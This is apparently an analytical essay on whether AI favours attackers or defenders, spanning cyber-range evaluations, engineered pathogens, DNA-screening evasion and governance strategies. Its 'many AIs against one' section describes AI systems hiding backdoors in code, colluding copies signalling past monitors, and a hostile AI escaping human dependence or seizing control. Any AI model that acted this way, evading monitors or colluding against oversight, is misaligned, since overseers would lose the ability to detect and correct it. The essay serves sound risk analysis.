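Three layers of security that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through 0.1%, provided that they fail independently. At that rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds. Cutting the share that gets through tenfold, to 0.01%, reduces this chance to 9.5%, but it goes back up to 63% if attackers make ten times as many attempts. Defenders therefore have to cut that share as fast as attempts multiply to keep the risk from rising.

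Attempted attacks seem to be increasing. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* says that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers used old weaknesses, and their tools could do nothing that an ordinary criminal couldn't, but the tools were faster, cheaper and more persistent. This suggests that the number of attempts (n) rose much more than the chance of each one succeeding (p).

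Attempts are often not independent, though. If 1,000 hospitals each have an independent 0.1% chance of being shut down by an attack, there is a 63% chance that at least one closes, but almost certainly no more than a handful will. If they all run the same program, and one flaw in it would let an attacker into all of them, the chance of any closure is only 0.1%, but all 1,000 would close on the same day. The average number of closures is one in both cases, but ambulances would have no other hospital to go to in the second.

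Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises p. Defenders learn too, and they can sometimes remove the attacker. If a failed attempt always led to arrest, a criminal with a 0.1% chance of success would get one try instead of a thousand. Removing attackers is a large part of why ordinary policing works, but it doesn't help much against a hacker in a country that won't arrest him.

The average harm h can also mislead. If 999 successful attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion, the worst attack does about 91% of the damage. A defence that stopped 99% of the ordinary attacks but missed that one would reduce the total damage by only 9%. An insurer can spread such losses over many years, but nobody can do that with an attack that ends civilisation. In Bostrom's example of 800 people who would each use a homemade nuclear bomb, police who had a 99.9% chance of stopping each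 one would still have a 55% chance of missing at least one.

### When both sides get better tools

If AI makes both attackers and defenders ten times as productive, it isn't obvious who gains. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use a function F(A, D) for an attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. Under many older definitions of the balance, only the ratio of A to D mattered, so an attacker who needed $3 million to beat a $1 million defence would need $6 million to beat a $2 million one. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this can't be right for defences such as a border wall. A wall along half the border does little good because attackers can go round it, so doubling the spending to finish it makes it much more than twice as effective.

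Their model of software works in a similar way. A program contains N unknown flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D at random and fixes them. For A and D up to N, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker has found is

S = A × (N − D) / N

The table takes a program with 100 flaws and has both sides find the same number. The last column follows from the same assumptions.

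| Flaws each side finds | Expected flaws only the attacker has | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | almost 100% |
| 50 | 25 | almost 100% |
| 90 | 9 | almost 100% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

At first, better tools help the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Beyond 50, better tools help the defender, because fewer flaws are left for the defender to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions.

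The last column is much less encouraging than the middle one. An attacker who needs only one flaw almost certainly has one until the defender has found all of them. A defender who has found 90 flaws is still not safe, despite being well into the part of the curve where further progress favours defence.

The model is too pessimistic in some respects. A defender may try harder than any one attacker. If the defender finds 99 of 100 flaws and the attacker finds only 10, the attacker has a 10% chance of having found the one the defender missed. One flaw is also often not enough to do damage if there are other layers of defence behind it. But programmers keep adding code with new flaws, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them.

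A lot also depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that more overlap favours the defender, and they think highly optimised tools might overlap more than human experts do. There is now some evidence for this. GLM-5.3 rediscovered the same unpublished flaw in Firefox's sandbox every time researchers had it build an attack. But GPT-6 Cyber found flaws in Firefox after Mythos had searched it, which is evidence against it.

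Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. A fully defended point must be safe, and some level of spending must allow the defender to defend every point. Below that level, some points must be exposed. An attack that fails at every point must also fail as a whole.

Missile defence probably breaks the second of these conditions, because interceptors get in each other's way and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. If A missiles face D interceptors, each interceptor hits with probability P, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability Q, the expected number of hits is

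Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

With two interceptors per missile, each 90% reliable, one missile in a hundred gets through. If every surviving missile hits, an attack with 100 missiles lands one hit on average, and an attack with 1,000 lands ten, even though the defender has also bought ten times as many interceptors.

### The historical record

Some people doubt that AI will much change the balance between attack and defence, because earlier technologies apparently didn't. Maxwell Tabarrok argues in an essay that the balance rarely changes, citing a chart of the share of humanity killed in war each year since 1400. That share varies wildly but has almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords to tanks and aircraft. Computing power became about ten million times cheaper after the 1970s, yet hackers haven't taken over the internet. He tentatively suggests that the balance rarely changes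 because attackers also have to defend. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and a hacker has to keep other hackers out.

*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* compares fears of a badly upset balance with predictions that oil shortages would bring down civilisation. High oil prices gave people a reason to find more oil and use less of it. More burglaries and hacks likewise give people a reason to buy better locks and write better software. This seems right for frequent, survivable attacks, since each one prompts more spending on defence, but spending prompted by attacks can't protect against a first attack that nobody survives.

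O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, finds the chart interesting but not very reassuring. He argues that war deaths don't measure the balance, because strong defences can make wars longer and therefore deadlier, as in the First World War. Machine guns and barbed wire had moved the balance a long way towards defence by then, which is also good evidence that technology can shift it. Even if the balance does tend to return to normal, one society could destroy another before it does.

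He adds that the deadliest wars have become deadlier over the centuries, even if the typical year hasn't. One reader replied that this may only be because wars now spread across more of the world. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the people in the country, but hardly changed the share killed worldwide because it was confined to one place. That explanation is reasonable, but the trend is still dangerous, because a single very bad war can do more harm if everyone can be drawn into it.

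The record is evidence against predictions that AI will soon make ordinary crime and war unmanageable. But it includes no case of a weapon that many people could make at home and that could kill millions, so we can learn little from it about the worst attacks.

### Computer networks

AISI has had to keep building harder networks for models to attack. In May 2026 it reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network, in 6 of 10 attempts. The model also broke into a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. At a 30% success rate, ten attempts give a 97% chance of breaking in at least once.

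The Last Ones was small and weakly defended, and its designers had planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder test with better security and no planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a range that imitates a company doing sensitive research, with three separately managed groups of Windows machines. The range signs or encrypts internal traffic, runs software that looks for intruders, and gives administrators a dedicated workstation. A model starts on a machine with network access but has no password. It has to take over the main administrator account for the research machines without being told how. The models designed experiments to test their theories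 about the network's defences, and built their own tools.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A thousand runs at that price would cost $168,000, which many criminal gangs could afford. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that a model solved it on the network's first use.

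AISI lists many reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' safeguards. No human team was watching for intruders, one of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked any security fixes from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. This made the test easier than AISI intended, but real networks contain many similar mistakes, so a defender may have fewer independent layers of protection than they are counting on.

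Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He expects open models to have similar abilities during 2027.

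Very good defences still seem to hold. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. GPT-6 Astra was also little better than its predecessor at evasion, scoring 52% against 51%. If that result carries over to real networks, a good team watching for intruders could be worth more than another layer of preventive security. Neither evaluation tested a model against a team of defenders with the same model, which is the most important case here.

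#### What AI can repair

AI can both find and fix software flaws. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the entrants' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software, and correctly fixed 43 of them. A fix took 45 minutes on average. Those systems are well over a year old, and Mozilla's experience with Firefox suggests that newer models find far more flaws.

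In terms of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, AI could push D close to N for sufficiently important programs. This is plausible for a browser, and Buterin's hope for nearly flawless software depends on it.

A perfect browser wouldn't protect most organisations, however. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual report began in one of four ways. Two of these were phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, and fixing code doesn't stop an employee from giving away a password. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if everyone has comparable tools for finding flaws, attackers' advantage will come from whatever AI does less well, such as recruiting insiders.

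*Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by AISI and the NCSC, describes other jobs for defenders' AI, including strengthening systems, detecting intruders and responding automatically. These could help when passwords are stolen. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many organisations struggle with even basic security, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about those that lag behind. A large technology company and a small clinic may face attackers using the same model, but probably only the company will have defenders using it too.

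### Engineered diseases

A software company can fix a flaw on a million computers overnight, but human immune systems can't be updated that way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that biology already favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage. Having a better model than the attacker may not help defenders. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an excellent protein-prediction model that can't find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

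The best evidence on whether AI helps novices in the laboratory comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 people tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole process, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

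Those percentages amount to about four people against five, which by a rough calculation is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance by three quarters or nearly tripling it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. These results are good evidence that AI in mid-2025 did not give novices the abilities of a virologist. They are much weaker evidence on whether it helped a little, which would still matter if many people tried.

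The models have also changed. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its successor solved it every time, so a test of last year's models can be a poor guide to this year's. Laboratory work may improve more slowly than hacking because much of it depends on hands-on practice. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by December.

Even the trial's low success rates aren't reassuring by themselves. If 20 people each had a 5.2% chance of succeeding, there would be a 66% chance that at least one did. But the participants were doing exercises in a working laboratory. A terrorist would also have to obtain the equipment and materials, find a pathogen that spreads, and avoid attracting attention, so defenders would have several chances to stop him.

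#### Screening, air and vaccines

One of those chances comes when he orders DNA. Screening works badly at present, for reasons that have little to do with AI. In 2024 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, and his colleagues reported that 36 of the 38 companies they tested sent them pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. AI can also redesign a dangerous protein so that screening software doesn't recognise it. A Microsoft-led team, Wittmann and colleagues, found this weakness and worked with screening companies to correct it. They reported in 2025 that the improved software caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

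A 3% miss rate is too high if someone can place a hundred orders and nothing happens when the software catches one, but it could be quite good if companies share information and the first suspicious order leads to a police investigation. Screening therefore needs investigators to follow up on flagged orders as well as better software, and the companies that don't screen need to start.

If a disease gets out, cleaner air could slow it. Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested far-UVC lamps in a room-sized chamber and found that they removed about 98% of airborne bacteria. Results in real buildings are weaker. In a trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes, Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) found no clear effect on their main measure, and about 12% fewer respiratory infections in a secondary analysis. The lamps were only in shared areas, so residents could still infect each other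 elsewhere. Nobody has shown that cleaning the air everywhere would achieve the fourfold reduction Buterin hopes for, though this trial doesn't rule it out.

Vaccines have the best record. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that Covid vaccines prevented about 14 million deaths in their first year. But regulators authorised the first of them about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Several governments now aim to cut this to 100 days. If cases of a disease doubled every three days, they would double 33 times in that period, enough to spread from one person to the whole world. If cleaner air and masks stretched the doubling time to ten days, cases would double only ten times, producing about a thousand for each initial case. Vaccines and measures that slow the spread are therefore much more valuable together than either is alone.

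Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for future work, but their conditions suggest a difference between vaccines and clean air. Vaccines resemble interceptors because each new disease needs its own, so an attacker who released ten diseases at once would force defenders to make ten vaccines. Clean air is more like the finished wall because it covers a route that many diseases share. A new airborne pathogen wouldn't require a new defence, though one that spreads by touch would get round it.

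### Many AIs against one

Buterin's critics doubted that people would have a trustworthy AI when they needed one. Suppose people do have one, and that a single very capable system turns hostile while many others, equally capable or somewhat weaker, stay loyal.

The defenders would start with most of the chips, money and legal authority, while the hostile AI would have to hide. A hacker needs to succeed only once, but an AI trying to take over the world may need many steps to succeed unnoticed, so the repeated-attempts formula now favours the defenders. If the AI's plan had 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of giving it away, the defenders would have a 64% chance of noticing before it finished.

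Weaker AI systems can also be useful monitors. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write programs and sometimes try to hide a backdoor in them. The much weaker GPT-3.5 rated how suspicious each program looked, and people checked the most suspicious ones. This caught many of the backdoors with a modest amount of human time, because it is often easier to notice something odd than to invent it. A real-world example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2, a model behind the frontier, to investigate its break-in.

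Being caught matters more to an AI than to an anonymous hacker. If a monitor catches nine attempts in ten and the owner shuts the AI down the first time it is caught, the AI has a 10% chance of succeeding before it is shut down. If the owner instead treats each incident as a bug and lets the AI keep running, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

One argument against relying on decentralised defence is that the defenders may be much weaker than they look. A modest difference in general ability can determine whether a model succeeds at a particular task. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are successive models from the same company, but on Zero Energy one always failed and the other always succeeded. A thousand copies of the weaker model might not help if they all got stuck at the same point.

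They might also turn hostile together. Demski's point about companies training their AIs in similar ways applies here, and even more strongly to copies of one model. AI Control treats this as a serious problem in its experiments. When GPT-4 checks its own work, the copy that writes the program and the copy that reviews it could cooperate, for instance by using a signal that people don't recognise. Using a weaker but more trustworthy monitor reduces that danger, but it widens the gap in ability between the monitor and the model it checks.

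Tabarrok explained the stable balance by saying that attackers need to defend themselves against their own inventions, but O'Keefe objects that an AI may not need to. In O'Keefe's crude example, an AI makes the air unbreathable, which would force people into sealed shelters but wouldn't hurt the AI if it no longer needed people to maintain it. A loyal AI of equal ability would have to protect billions of fragile people, while the hostile one would have to protect only some computers. One reader therefore thought that wars between humans were the wrong comparison, and that people should look at what humans did to buffalo. O'Keefe agreed that this might be closer, but replied that it still makes sense to ask how humans, who are currently in control, could defend things like nuclear command systems.

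The outcome probably depends on how long the hostile AI must rely on people before it can act on its own. If it needs human workers, bank accounts and rented data centres for several years, many weaker systems will have a good chance to notice it. Yudkowsky instead expects an AI that can quickly invent a weapon nobody else understands and make it in secret, which would leave them hardly any chance. Nobody has evidence about an AI that capable, and the experiments with weak monitors all involve systems that people could switch off.

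### How close each field is to adequate defence

In computer security, societies have so far kept functioning despite the attacks that got through. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 80 were nationally significant, and Britain's essential services kept running. When an attack that appeared to be AI-enabled disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions that November, some online services failed but regular benefit payments continued. Defence has been good enough to avoid long national breakdowns, but not to protect many individual companies. Most of the evidence comes from before criminals could download anything like GPT-6 Astra, and the NCSC thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. The best-defended networks will probably cope. The main worry is a simultaneous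 attack on thousands of poorly defended networks that share a supplier, which no published test measures.

In biology, defence has not faced a serious test, because very few people have tried to start a pandemic. Attacks may have been rare more because they are difficult and unappealing than because of any defence. The screening results show that current barriers could be made much stronger at little cost. Clean air and faster vaccines could make a large difference, but hardly any buildings have clean air, and nobody has yet delivered a new vaccine in 100 days. If the tolerable level is no engineered pandemic in a generation, there is no good reason to think existing defences would meet it once many people could start one.

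For a hostile AI, nobody can yet estimate p or even say what would count as an attempt. Monitoring seems able to contain systems like today's if somebody acts on the warnings. Nobody knows whether it would contain a superintelligence, and if it failed, there might be no second chance to mount a defence.

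## Which assumptions lead to which conclusion

Nobody can yet show that defence would be good enough against an engineered disease or a hostile superintelligence, so every plan depends on an assumption about whether it would be. The table lists what has to be true for each plan to work. "Prevention by states" covers both the threat of sabotage and the treaty that MIRI drafted.

| | Decentralised defence | National race | Pivotal act | Prevention by states |
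|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which version of the premise? | Capabilities get cheap, and no halt lasts for ever | Rivals are close behind and may steal the weights | Rivals will soon build it too, then ever weaker groups | Rivals will build it unless governments stop them |
| Is defence adequate once dangerous AI is common? | Yes | Only if the leader builds it first | No | No |
| Can people build it without central control? | Yes | No | Irrelevant, since defence fails | Not relied on |
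| Is a lead decisive? | No, or not quickly | Yes | Yes, for long enough to act | Possibly, so nobody may have one |
| Can the leader control its AI? | Somebody must control a good one | Yes | Yes, for one task | Too doubtful to rely on |
| Can the leader be trusted with the power? | No | Yes, if it is an elected government | Yes, until the danger is over | No single leader can |
| Can others' projects be found and stopped? | For a year or two | Yes, once the leader has won | Yes, with a very powerful AI | Yes, while they need big data centres |

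The argument for decentralised defence assumes that a lead in AI is worth less than Aschenbrenner thinks. Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that powerful AI would speed up defence as well. If the strongest AI could turn the world's fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest could install sensors, lamps and air filters in our buildings by then. This seems right if the second-strongest AI is only slightly weaker and the strongest one doesn't interfere.

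Of the three strategies, a national race needs the most things to go right. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists seven difficulties. The project has to keep its lead, keep its AI away from terrorists, avoid a war, get past any technical limits, avoid building a misaligned system, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and prevent a power grab at home. If each had an independent 90% chance of going well, the chance of all seven going well would be 48%. Success at one would probably help with others, which would raise the figure, but 90% is generous for some of them.

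### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose Buterin is wrong only in thinking that defence is adequate. Barnett and Scher, who work on governance at MIRI, think he is wrong about this because some weapons, such as biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. If defence is inadequate, people couldn't live with the spread of the technology, and somebody would have to prevent it. Buterin would still distrust central power, so he would presumably favour a treaty that limits everyone equally, rather than an American monopoly.

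If defence is adequate but only governments can provide it, by requiring air filters in every building and screening every DNA order, then decentralised defence fails as a programme. But a national race doesn't follow, because a country can install air filters without having the best AI in the world.

Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on a lead being decisive. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares a cooperative version of defence with a national race and a global moratorium, and ties the value of a lead to how fast AI spreads. If others can always catch up quickly, countries may never gain a large advantage over each other, and ordinary deterrence could keep the peace. If AI improves much faster than it spreads, large gaps open and the pressure to race grows. This weakens the argument for racing because AI spreads, since a winner gains less the faster rivals can copy it.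 Aschenbrenner avoids the contradiction only because he thinks better security would slow the copying.

If a lead is decisive but the leader can't control its AI, it doesn't matter who wins. The same analysis calls this a "suicide race" and favours a moratorium.

If the leader can control its AI but people can't trust the leader, the race could end in tyranny. Aschenbrenner trusts American institutions to prevent this, and points out in *Situational Awareness* that nobody keeps nuclear weapons in check by letting many companies have their own. His argument is a good reason to prefer a government to a chief executive, but it gives people in other countries much less reason to prefer one government to an agreement between several.

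The choice between a pivotal act and a treaty depends on whether ordinary governments can find and stop dangerous projects. Yudkowsky and MIRI's governance researchers agree that superintelligence built soon would probably kill everyone. In 2022 Yudkowsky concluded that stopping careless projects would take a powerful AI, while Barnett and Scher, at MIRI, think governments could do it, largely by controlling chips. If governments couldn't, people who thought defence was hopeless would be left with a pivotal act or the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes.

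These assumptions tend to change together. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* points out that when alignment is harder, defenders have more trouble building an AI they can rely on and more unaligned systems to defend against. Having less time also favours attackers, because one attacker can use a new technology as soon as it works, but a defence may need a whole society to adopt it.

The comparison therefore depends mostly on how hard alignment is and how soon AI can replace any remote worker. If alignment is easy, the analysis favours cooperative defence when there is plenty of time and a race when there are less than five years, but it leans towards a moratorium when only a year or two is left. If alignment is very hard, the analysis favours a moratorium unless such AI is decades away.

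That comparison treats the difficulty of alignment as known. Someone who is unsure of it should be more cautious than the most likely case suggests. If there is a 20% chance that alignment is too hard for a rushed project to solve, a race has about a 20% chance of killing everyone, even though alignment is probably easy.

### How much risk would justify force?

Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures as low, middling or high on four risks: loss of control, misuse, war and permanent bad government. A worldwide halt is low on every risk except bad government, where it is middling. An American national project is high on everything except misuse. Private development with little regulation is high on misuse and loss of control, and a future that relies on the threat of sabotage is high on war. The ratings make the halt look better than it otherwise would because they assume governments have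 already agreed to it, and the difficulty of reaching that agreement is counted as a separate drawback.

An invented example shows what happens when prevention is itself dangerous. Suppose widely held AI has the same chance r of causing a catastrophe each year. If r is 1%, the risk over ten years is 9.6%. If r is 10%, it is 65%. Somebody could remove the danger by force, but the attempt has a chance c of ending in a catastrophe of its own, such as a nuclear war. The two options are equally risky when

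r = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/Y)

where Y is the number of dangerous years that force removes. With c at 30% and Y at ten, they are equal at about 3.5% a year. Force would be a terrible idea at 1% and much the safer choice at 10%.

| Case, with a 30% chance that force ends in catastrophe | Yearly risk at which force breaks even |
|---|---|
| Force removes ten years of danger | 3.5% |
| Force removes thirty years of danger | 1.2% |
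| Without force, improving defences cut the yearly risk by a fifth each year, for ten years | 7.8% in the first year |
| Force works for five of the ten years, then the danger returns | 6.9% |
| Force has only an even chance of working | 6.0% |
| Force works for two of the ten years, then the danger returns | 16% |

A longer horizon favours force because a constant yearly risk eventually makes catastrophe almost certain. But if improving defences cut the yearly risk by a fifth each year, starting from 7%, the total risk over all future time is only 30%. Whether defences will keep improving therefore matters more than how many years are counted.

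Prevention that only delays the danger isn't worth such a high risk of causing a catastrophe itself, unless people use the time well. If they used the two years in the last row to build defences that halved the risk in the other eight years, the annual risk at which prevention breaks even would fall from 16% to 5.7%. A less dangerous delay is also much easier to justify. If a two-year pause had only a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, it would break even at an annual risk of about 1%, without any improvement in defences.

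The example treats every catastrophe as equally bad. Someone who thinks a nuclear war would be a tenth as bad as human extinction would accept force once the yearly risk of extinction from AI reached about 0.3%. But a yearly rate doesn't describe Yudkowsky's fear very well, since he expects the first unaligned superintelligence to kill everyone whether or not AI is widely held. He would compare the chance that a pivotal act causes a catastrophe with the chance that somebody builds that system if nobody acts. He thinks the second is close to certain, which is why he would tolerate such a dangerous act.

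Nobody knows r or c, and reasonable people could easily disagree about either by a factor of ten. Evidence from today's attacks can help us estimate r, but there is hardly any evidence about c.

### Spread as a reason to halt

The spread of AI can be a reason to want a halt, though people usually treat it as a reason to think a halt is futile. Suppose a company is deciding whether to train a model that would let a novice design a new pathogen. If it trains the model, others will be able to make cheap equivalents within a few years, and somebody may steal the weights sooner. Once the capability has spread, nobody can take it back. If defences won't be ready by then, the decision whether to train the model is the last chance to control what happens. The company can still decide whom to sell the model to and whether to publish it, but those decisions mostly affect how soon novices get the capability.

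Barnett and Scher make the related point that when systems useful for AI research spread, more groups can work at the frontier, which makes a pause harder to coordinate. A government that expects to want a halt one day therefore has a reason to start one before those systems spread.

Toner's distinction between frontier and fixed-capability targets supports this argument too. The pathogen model is a frontier target until somebody builds it. After that, it is a fixed-capability target, which gets harder to control each year. Toner says her case against non-proliferation doesn't apply to frontier targets, so someone could accept her whole case and still want to halt the largest projects.

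A halt delays the capability, perhaps by a long time, but doesn't rule it out. It takes away the help that latecomers get from a leader, including the knowledge that the capability is possible and the chance to train on the outputs of the leader's model. But better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of building even the first version, so each year more people will be able to choose to build it. Developers also often don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so they would have to stop well before the danger and give up some useful and harmless models.

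The usual reply is that rivals will build the model anyway. *The Selfish Moratorium* summarises the reasoning as "If we stop and they don't, they win everything", and then questions it. The reply depends on the rivals claim, that a competitor is about to create a new capability. The cost claim, that existing capabilities get cheaper, isn't enough. The reply also works only against a proposal for one company or country to stop alone. If the proposal is for all the leading developers to stop together, the objector needs the halt claim, that no such agreement can last, which has the least evidence behind it.

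#### Would rivals want to stop?

Whether an agreement could last depends partly on what each side would gain by breaking it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Suppose building them costs a country 1, and getting them before its opponent lets it take 2 from that opponent. If only one country builds them, it gains 1 overall and its opponent loses 2. If both build them, each loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by building, whatever the other does.

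Deciding whether to use the weapons is different when both sides can destroy each other. Each side prefers peace as long as the other keeps it, and wants to attack only if it expects to be attacked. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may settle for a hare if they doubt their partners. The two sides need trust or inspections to make an agreement work, but neither has to give up something it would rather do.

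Superintelligence is more like a stag hunt if the winner is likely to die with everyone else. Take a government that values winning the race at V and counts a catastrophe as a loss of D, both compared with a joint pause. If the chance of catastrophe is p, breaking the pause is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × V > p × D

With a 15% risk of catastrophe, the government should keep to the pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about six times as bad as winning would be good. With a 1% risk, the threshold rises to about a hundred times.

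*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller model with a figure of 15%, which is based on expert surveys, though the paper warns that such estimates are very uncertain. In this model, pausing is in a country's own interest when the risk is above a threshold, which can differ between countries. If the risk is above both countries' thresholds, both pause. Otherwise, they race, fail to coordinate, or face different incentives because one is ahead.

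All of this depends on how large governments believe the risk is. A president who thinks the risk is 1% may break an agreement that would be in his interest if the risk were 15%. He may also race because he thinks his rival believes the risk is 1%. "Rivals will build it anyway" is therefore partly a prediction about how worried rivals are, and evidence of danger could make it false.

### Which plans fit together?

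#### Defence with a brief delay

Buterin and Toner can consistently favour some delay, because they deny only that anyone can stop the spread for good. Favouring delay makes sense if defences can become adequate soon after the delay ends, and if the delay holds back attackers more than defenders.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) shows that the second condition can fail. In Commey's model, skilled attackers and ordinary defenders each find a substitute for a withheld AI model after a random time. In the illustrative baseline, this takes attackers about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. After a year, 61% of the skilled attackers have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders. Withholding the model works best against small-time criminals, because they may have no other way to get the capability, so the claim that "they will get it anyway" is less convincing about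 them than about spies.

Giving selected defenders the model first can correct the imbalance. They benefit fully only if they finish their work before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the model's public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the public release comes after τ years, the chance of that is

[μ / (μ + λ)] × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

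Under Commey's baseline assumptions about attackers, a defender who needs a year on average has a 32% chance with a six-month head start and a 44% chance with a one-year head start. A defender who needs only three months has a 74% chance with a six-month head start. Helping defenders work faster can therefore do more than doubling their head start. Each of the four release policies in the model, from controlled access to almost unrestricted publication, comes out best under some assumptions, so Commey does not conclude that companies should always publish or always withhold.

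#### A race followed by non-proliferation

Aschenbrenner wants to win the race first and then restrict everyone else. These aims are consistent because he thinks AI will spread only if nobody secures the laboratories and enforces limits. But racing produces dangerous systems sooner, so the winner would also have to start policing ever smaller projects sooner.

According to *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, governments would also find it far harder to switch from a race to cooperation or a moratorium than from cooperation to another strategy, because racing undermines the trust that an agreement needs. Aschenbrenner can answer that a winner with a decisive advantage wouldn't need trust, but his non-proliferation regime would then depend entirely on that advantage and on the winner using it well. Buterin objects in *d/acc* that this plan could combine the flaws of a race with those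 of centralisation. He seems right if the lead is shorter than Aschenbrenner hopes.

#### A race with the threat of sabotage

A government can't both secure its national AI project against rivals and rely on mutual assured AI malfunction, which reassures rivals by leaving the project exposed to them. Aschenbrenner wants data centres that the best spies in the world can't enter. Barnett and Scher note that the threat of sabotage works only if security is strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

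#### A halt with defence

A halt is compatible with better defences, since a halt applies to systems that nobody has built yet, and defence is the only protection against capabilities that have already spread. The two compete for money and political attention, but less than one might expect, because different people would do the work of tracking chips and filtering air.

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop AI development worldwide, before deciding whether to use it. Buterin's soft pause is a similar mechanism. The proposals differ mainly in how long a halt would last. Buterin envisages one or two years because he expects defences to improve quickly. Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last decades, because they doubt that defences will ever be enough and think alignment may take that long. People who disagree about this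 could still build the switch together and argue later about when AI development should resume.

Ending a long halt would be dangerous too. If chips kept improving while frontier research was banned, developers could use the new chips as soon as the ban ended, and AI might suddenly become much more capable. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* calls this a hardware overhang. Governments could reduce the overhang by also limiting chip production, or by gradually raising the permitted size of training runs.

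#### Spreading AI now and halting it later

Some supporters of open models might say that companies should publish everything now and stop if something dangerous appears. This is consistent for models of little use in AI research, but much less so for models that could help their owners reach the frontier, because each release of such a model adds people who would have to agree to a later halt or be forced to stop. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* recommends cooperative defence as the default partly because governments can switch from it to a race or a moratorium if it fails. They keep that option only if the systems needed to restart frontier research haven't spread to people who would refuse to stop.
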